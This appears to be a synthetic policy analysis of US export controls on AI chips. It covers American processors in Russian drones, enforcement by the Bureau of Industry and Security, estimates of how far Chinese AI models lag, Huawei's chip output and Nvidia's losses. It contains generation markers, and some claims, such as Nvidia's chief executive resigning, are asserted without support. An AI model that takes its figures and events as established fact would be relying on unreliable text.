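An A100 performs 19.5 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations a second, or 19,500 gigaflops. That is 3,900 times the old 5-gigaflop limit for military users, assuming that a graphics processor counts as a microprocessor. Many of the Xilinx chips are field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase, so they have no fixed arithmetic width or speed to compare with 32 bits and 5 gigaflops.

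### US processors in Russian weapons

The Russian evidence is unusually direct because investigators can take captured weapons apart. For *Silicon Lifeline* (2022), the Royal United Services Institute, a London defense research institute, examined 27 Russian weapons and military systems and found at least 450 kinds of foreign-made parts, most of them from American companies. The Kyiv School of Economics later listed about 2,800 foreign parts from Russian weapons, roughly 70% of them from U.S.-based companies.

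Most of those parts are not processors, and some of the processors are slow. The table applies the 5-gigaflop, 32-bit test to three processors that investigators have found in attack drones.

| Processor | Drone | Width | Peak speed | Meets the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments TMS320F28335 | Geran-2, the Russian-made version of Iran's Shahed-136 | 32 bits | 0.3 gigaflops | No |
| Nvidia Jetson TX2 | Lancet | 64 bits | About 665 gigaflops | Yes |
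| Nvidia Jetson Orin | V2U | 64 bits | Over 600 gigaflops | Yes |

The Texas Instruments chip runs at 150 MHz and completes one 32-bit multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, which gives 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 gigaflops. The rule's threshold of 5 gigaflops is nearly 17 times that speed, so the rule doesn't cover the chip, which helps fly a drone that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities in very large numbers. The Jetsons are small computers that process video on board robots and cameras. Their ordinary processor cores alone exceed 5 gigaflops, so the doubt about graphics chips doesn't affect them. But even the fastest Jetson Orin has a TPP of about 1,100, which is below every AI chip limit.

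The speed test makes little difference to Russia now, because all three processors need a license regardless of speed. The chips still reach Russia. Some were probably in warehouses there before the invasion, but investigators have also found parts made after it. Cheap chips that distributors sell by the million are much harder to track than $30,000 accelerators, and many pass through companies in China and Hong Kong that don't have to explain their sales to the United States.

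### What BIS can check

BIS has a small budget and staff for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2025 and $235 million for fiscal 2026. The servers in the Supermicro case alone were worth more than ten times the 2026 amount. The agency has fewer than 600 employees to write the rules, review license applications and investigate violations for every kind of controlled good. In 2025, it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

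BIS also carries out roughly 1,500 inspections of foreign buyers a year, but these don't always work. In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer went to inspect some of the Supermicro servers. According to the indictment, the servers had already gone to China, and Sun helped arrange for dummies to replace them. Inside mainland China, BIS can inspect only with the Chinese government's cooperation.

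More money for enforcement should help, but most enforcement comes too late to keep the chips out. Investigators who catch a repeat smuggler can reconstruct earlier shipments, so detecting old sales is easier than stopping new ones. The $510 million worth of servers allegedly left for China in spring 2025, but prosecutors didn't announce charges until March 2026, and Liaw isn't due in court until May 2027. By then, the chips could have been used to train models for two years.

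More prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing. Epoch AI found that smuggling grew between 2024 and 2025, but it attributed part of the increase to tighter rules and thought the breakup of several large operations might reduce smuggling. BIS can't measure the trend from its current inspections because it sends officers where it suspects trouble, which is the best way to catch smugglers but reveals little about how common they are. If BIS also visited 200 randomly chosen foreign data centers and counted the chips, it would have a first real estimate of how many go missing.

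## Whether the limits slow Chinese AI and what they cost

Chinese companies have obtained many restricted chips, but the limits could still hold them back by making those chips scarce and expensive. Most measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models four to nine months behind the best American ones. It is much harder to tell how much of that gap comes from the limits.

### How far behind the best Chinese models are

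In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated until then, and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. CAISI compared 35 models using their results on 16 benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. It gave each model an ability score and each question a difficulty score, so that the difference between the two predicts the chance of a right answer. Exam boards use a similar method to compare students who sat different papers.

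DeepSeek V4 scored 800 points, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

DeepSeek reported that V4 performed as well as American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test questions. On one mathematics contest, DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both got 96%. On PortBench, a set of programming tasks that CAISI keeps private, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can train for public tests, and a test on which every good model gets nearly full marks can't show which is better. CAISI belongs to the government that sets the export limits, but it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results.

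Gaps stated as percentages have the same problem, because a few points near the top of a scale can represent many months of work. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed by 3% on the LiveBench benchmark (81.1 points against 83.4), down from 9% in May. Its analyst thought this cast doubt on the long-term American lead, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford University's AI Index had found a gap of 2.7% in March, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

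Several groups have measured the lag in months, mostly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI combined many benchmarks into one index. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, compared models by the length, in human working hours, of the tasks they can complete half the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares only cyber skills. CAISI (2026) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it similar overall to an American model from six months earlier.

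| Source | Period | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI | June 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | From January 2026 | Best open-weight models, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Best open-weight models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | November 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber skills | 6 to 7 months |

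Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief described the report as partly advocacy. The report also calculated that the length of tasks open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would overtake closed ones in about a year.

The gap also varies by task. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models at coding the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). British and American government testers then gave K3 a task more relevant to a policy that aims to reduce military risk, a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

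Chinese models lost ground in the fall. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 ranked third in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that the lag could reach nine months. Part of the drop may come from tests that Artificial Analysis added to the index. The rule on remote access can't have caused much of the drop, because it took effect on November 19 and large models take months to develop.

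Supporters of a fixed ceiling expected China to fall further behind each year. Before this fall, the lag showed no such trend. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A steady lag in months can still mean a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. Epoch's data also start after the October 2022 rule, so they can't show whether the lag was shorter before the limits.

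### Who has the computing power

The difference in hardware is much larger. Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that about 72% of the computing power in the world's AI chips since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China made for itself. It also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

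Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the computing power of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which therefore has the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s.

Counts like these probably understate what Chinese companies can use. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. Epoch AI's count by owner excludes smuggled chips. In a count by location, a chip that ByteDance rents in Malaysia is also counted as Malaysia's. The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that chips abroad could supply a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. If rentals already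 supplied a third and the 10% excluded them, Chinese companies would be using about 15% of the world's total.

A lead of seven to one is roughly what supporters of a fixed ceiling wanted, but the limits may not be the only reason for it. American companies also have more money to spend. According to the Stanford figures, private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI.

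That comparison exaggerates the difference because it leaves out what large listed companies spend from their own revenue. Tencent's capital spending alone was 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the three months to September 2026. Its executives were also complaining about a chip shortage, so money was probably not the main constraint for the largest Chinese companies.

### Why so many more chips buy only a few months

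Epoch AI's records for the summer of 2025 suggest that a model's ability depends only loosely on how much computing was used to train it. Alibaba released a version of its Qwen3 model in July, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks later. GPT-5 took an estimated 14 times as much computing to train as Qwen3, and scored 150 on Epoch AI's index to Qwen3's 145. xAI's Grok 4 took about 100 times as much as Qwen3 and scored 147. The training figures for the American models are rough guesses, but the pattern would hold unless they were very far off.

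Better methods could explain part of this. Chinese developers also concentrate on fewer uses. Z.ai's flagship models handled only text for a long time, which helped the company compete with larger rivals, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. It adds that American companies sell training data to Chinese developers, a trade that chip limits don't affect. These explanations support critics who think developers can work around the limits. But American companies can adopt the same methods and run them on more chips, so better methods alone don't explain why the gap would stay small.

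Copying might explain why Chinese models remain behind American ones. In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's answers, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies, including the FBI, accused Chinese developers of targeted distillation of advanced US models, The Korea Times reported. Several Chinese companies deny relying on it. A developer that copies will tend to stay a few months behind the leader whatever chips it has, because it has to wait for each new American model to come out.

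The gap may instead have widened in the fall because distillation became harder. Anthropic described stronger defenses against it in October, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble with such defenses. If Chinese progress depended heavily on copying American models, protecting those models could slow Chinese AI more than lowering the chip limits again would.

Chinese developers have probably trained important models on restricted chips that were smuggled or rented, so the small gap is weak evidence of what the limits would do if everyone obeyed them.

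No government can run the experiment needed to separate these causes. The November 2026 rule may come close to such an experiment, because it cuts off rented chips without restricting methods or data. Researchers could compare companies that relied heavily on rentals with those that had enough chips at home, and see whose next models arrive late. The comparison would work only if American defenses against copying affected both groups equally.

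### What Chinese companies say about shortages

Two days after BIS announced the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably slow the training of Tencent's next model. But the company didn't expect much harm to its cloud revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won’t hurt cloud revenue*. The cloud business mostly runs trained models, which Tencent can now do on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips.

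Tencent has divided its work this way for years. BusinessLIVE's *Tencent has Nvidia AI chip stockpile but is now looking local* (2023) reported that in November 2023 the company had enough Nvidia chips for "at least a couple more generations" of its main model. It planned to keep them for training and run finished models on weaker chips. Stockpiles like this help explain why the early limits had so little visible effect. By 2025, chip shortages were slowing the growth of Tencent's cloud business because the company kept its chips for its own use.

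Alibaba also warned that the November rule could affect its plans for data centers abroad, CNA reported. Z.ai has allegedly delayed new models because it has less access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American limits, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but Huawei sells the replacement chips and so has a commercial interest in making that claim.

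Lau's remarks support the case for controlling who uses computing power, since the rental limit seems to affect training, the use that BIS worries about most. But his remarks were a forecast, and a company that expects its model to be late has a reason to blame an outside cause. He also expected the rule to speed up the development of Chinese chips, which is what people who favor selling China older American chips fear most.

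### How many AI chips China can make

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI has estimated its output in detail.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but its chips provide less than 4% as much computing power in total. The upper end of Epoch AI's range is 6%. The count omits other Chinese designers such as Alibaba, which claimed in September that its new Zhenwu V900 was the most powerful AI chip in China.

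Huawei's new Ascend 950 is less powerful than its older Ascend 910C. The 950 performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000. That is about half the H100's TPP and well below the 910C's, which is roughly 12,500. Each 910C contained two large dies, and TSMC reportedly made many of the dies used in these chips. Huawei now depends much more on China's SMIC, whose manufacturing process is less refined. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950 to lose fewer of them to defects.

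Memory is a tighter constraint. Epoch AI built its estimate for 2026 from the memory that Huawei could obtain:

- 750,000 chips use a slower kind of memory, which China can make in large quantities.
- 430,000 older 910Cs use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in 2025.
- 240,000 use HBM made in China.
- 80,000 use other smuggled HBM.

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile this year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei's computing output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

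These estimates are good evidence that the December 2024 control on memory and the rules that keep TSMC from making Huawei's chips work. They also suggest that China can't quickly replace the American AI chips it is denied. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundredfold increase from nearly 4% would take Huawei well past Nvidia's current output.

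Comparing chips by TPP overstates Huawei's disadvantage for some buyers. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit speed per dollar, but the two chips provide equal memory bandwidth per dollar, and bandwidth matters most when a chip generates text for a few users at a time. Nvidia's software is still much better, so its overall advantage is probably larger than these figures.

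Companies have also begun to train models on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If the claim is true, Chinese chips are good enough to train very large models, and the main question is how many China can make.

### Whether the limits created Huawei's market

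China was building its own chip industry to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 limits. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and adopted targets for making more of its own chips in 2015. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, and SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips by the summer of 2022. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* also dates China's chip effort to well before the AI boom.

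The export limits may have given Chinese chipmakers customers. In 2023, after nine years of state support for China's chip industry, Nvidia still had about 90% of the country's AI chip market. The search engine company Baidu ordered 1,600 Huawei chips that year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share had fallen from 95% to zero. By July 2026, Nvidia described itself as practically shut out of the Chinese market for data center computing, according to Financiarul's *SUA au emis regula care cere licență pentru unele cipuri Nvidia* (2026). These figures cover open sales. Nvidia's share of the chips Chinese companies use is higher because of smuggling and rentals.

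The timing fits Huang's argument that the limits helped Huawei. But Beijing's policy became much stricter over the same period, and when Washington allowed H200 sales in 2026, Chinese officials held back most of the chips. They might have done the same without American limits, once Huawei had chips to sell.

To separate the effect of the limits from that of state support, researchers could compare AI chips with ordinary Chinese chips that received similar support but faced no American sales limits. If Chinese makers' share of their home market grew much faster for AI chips, the limits would be a likely cause. The comparison has to use market shares instead of sales because the AI boom raised demand for all AI chips. Researchers could also compare Chinese companies that lost access to Nvidia's chips at different times. If the limits drove the switch to Huawei, a company already on the Entity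 List in 2022 would have switched sooner than one that could keep buying Nvidia's A800 and H800 for another year.

Limits on chip sales to China may raise demand for Huawei's chips, but American controls on memory and chipmaking machines restrict how many it can make. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, letting Nvidia sell H200s in China would take few sales away from it, though competition could still lower Huawei's prices and slow the spread of its software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer training on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

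### What the limits cost American suppliers

The best-known economic study of the costs is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (2024), by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and three colleagues. They identified American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had put under export controls by name, and compared them with other American suppliers. The affected suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to what the wider market's movements would predict, a total loss of about $130 billion in market value. Their profits, bank loans and employment also fell. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some that BIS hadn't targeted, and the study found no sign that they replaced those customers with buyers at home or in friendly countries.

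These results support the critics, but they concern controls on named customers, which cover far more than AI chips. Unlike an AI chip maker during a shortage, a maker of ordinary parts may have no other buyers waiting when it loses a customer. Share prices may also have fallen because investors expected relations with China to worsen generally.

Nvidia's accounts give a more direct view of the AI chip limits.

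| Event | Loss | What reduced it or came in alongside |
|---|---|---|
| H20 license requirement, April 2025 | $4.5 billion charge for stock and orders; $2.5 billion unshipped that quarter; about $8 billion of later orders lost | $650 million of H20s sold outside China the next quarter, which let Nvidia reverse $180 million of the charge |
| H200 stock, first half of fiscal 2027 | $0.4 billion charge | Licensed H200 sales to China, under 1% of data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026 |
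| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Forecast loss of $44 billion to $62 billion of data center revenue in the next year | Orders from other customers, according to Nvidia |

The figure of about $8 billion comes from Computer Weekly's *Nvidia takes $4.5bn hit due to export restrictions*. Adding the H20 losses together would count some chips twice, because Nvidia wrote off part of the same stock that it couldn't sell. The H200 charge is a poor measure of what the American limits cost, since Beijing was the main obstacle to those sales. AMD also lost money on a chip made for China, taking a charge of about $800 million over the MI308 in 2025.

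The investment bank Jefferies made the forecast for the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Nvidia's Colette Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue, because demand for the company's advanced chips already exceeded supply. Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, excluding any licensed Hopper sales to China. Analysts had expected $125.25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia ‘no longer’ shipping Hopper data centre AI chips to China*.

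If Nvidia's revenue stayed at $130 billion a quarter for a year, the Jefferies range would be 8% to 12% of that year's revenue. Both sides could be right. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and has orders for 140, including 20 from data centers with Chinese customers. If those 20 orders disappear, it still sells all 100. It loses sales only when its output catches up with the remaining demand, though it may have less room to raise prices before then.

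Kress's answer weakens Nvidia's earlier argument against the limits. In May 2025, when she was finance chief, she warned that losing the Chinese market would have a "material adverse impact" on the company. But if other buyers take every chip, the limits can't be reducing the revenue that pays for Nvidia's research, contrary to some critics' fears. That strengthens the case for the limits as long as the shortage lasts.

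Investors seemed more worried on the day BIS announced the rule. Nvidia's shares fell 4.1%, according to *KI-Chips*, an article on a German investment site. Nvidia has about 24 billion shares, so its market value fell by roughly $160 billion. But an index of chip companies fell 5.3%, so little of Nvidia's drop seems specific to the company. Huang had also resigned four days earlier, and Nvidia was due to report its results the next day.

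Some of the cost falls outside the United States. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that data centers in Asia that had served Chinese customers now have more computing power than they can rent out. Their owners have already paid Nvidia for the chips, so they bear the loss first, but they may then order fewer chips.

The loss Huang warns about most wouldn't show up in any of these accounts for years. If Huawei wins over Chinese developers for good, it could then compete for customers in other countries. It has few chips to spare for them yet, because its output is small and there is a large unmet demand at home.
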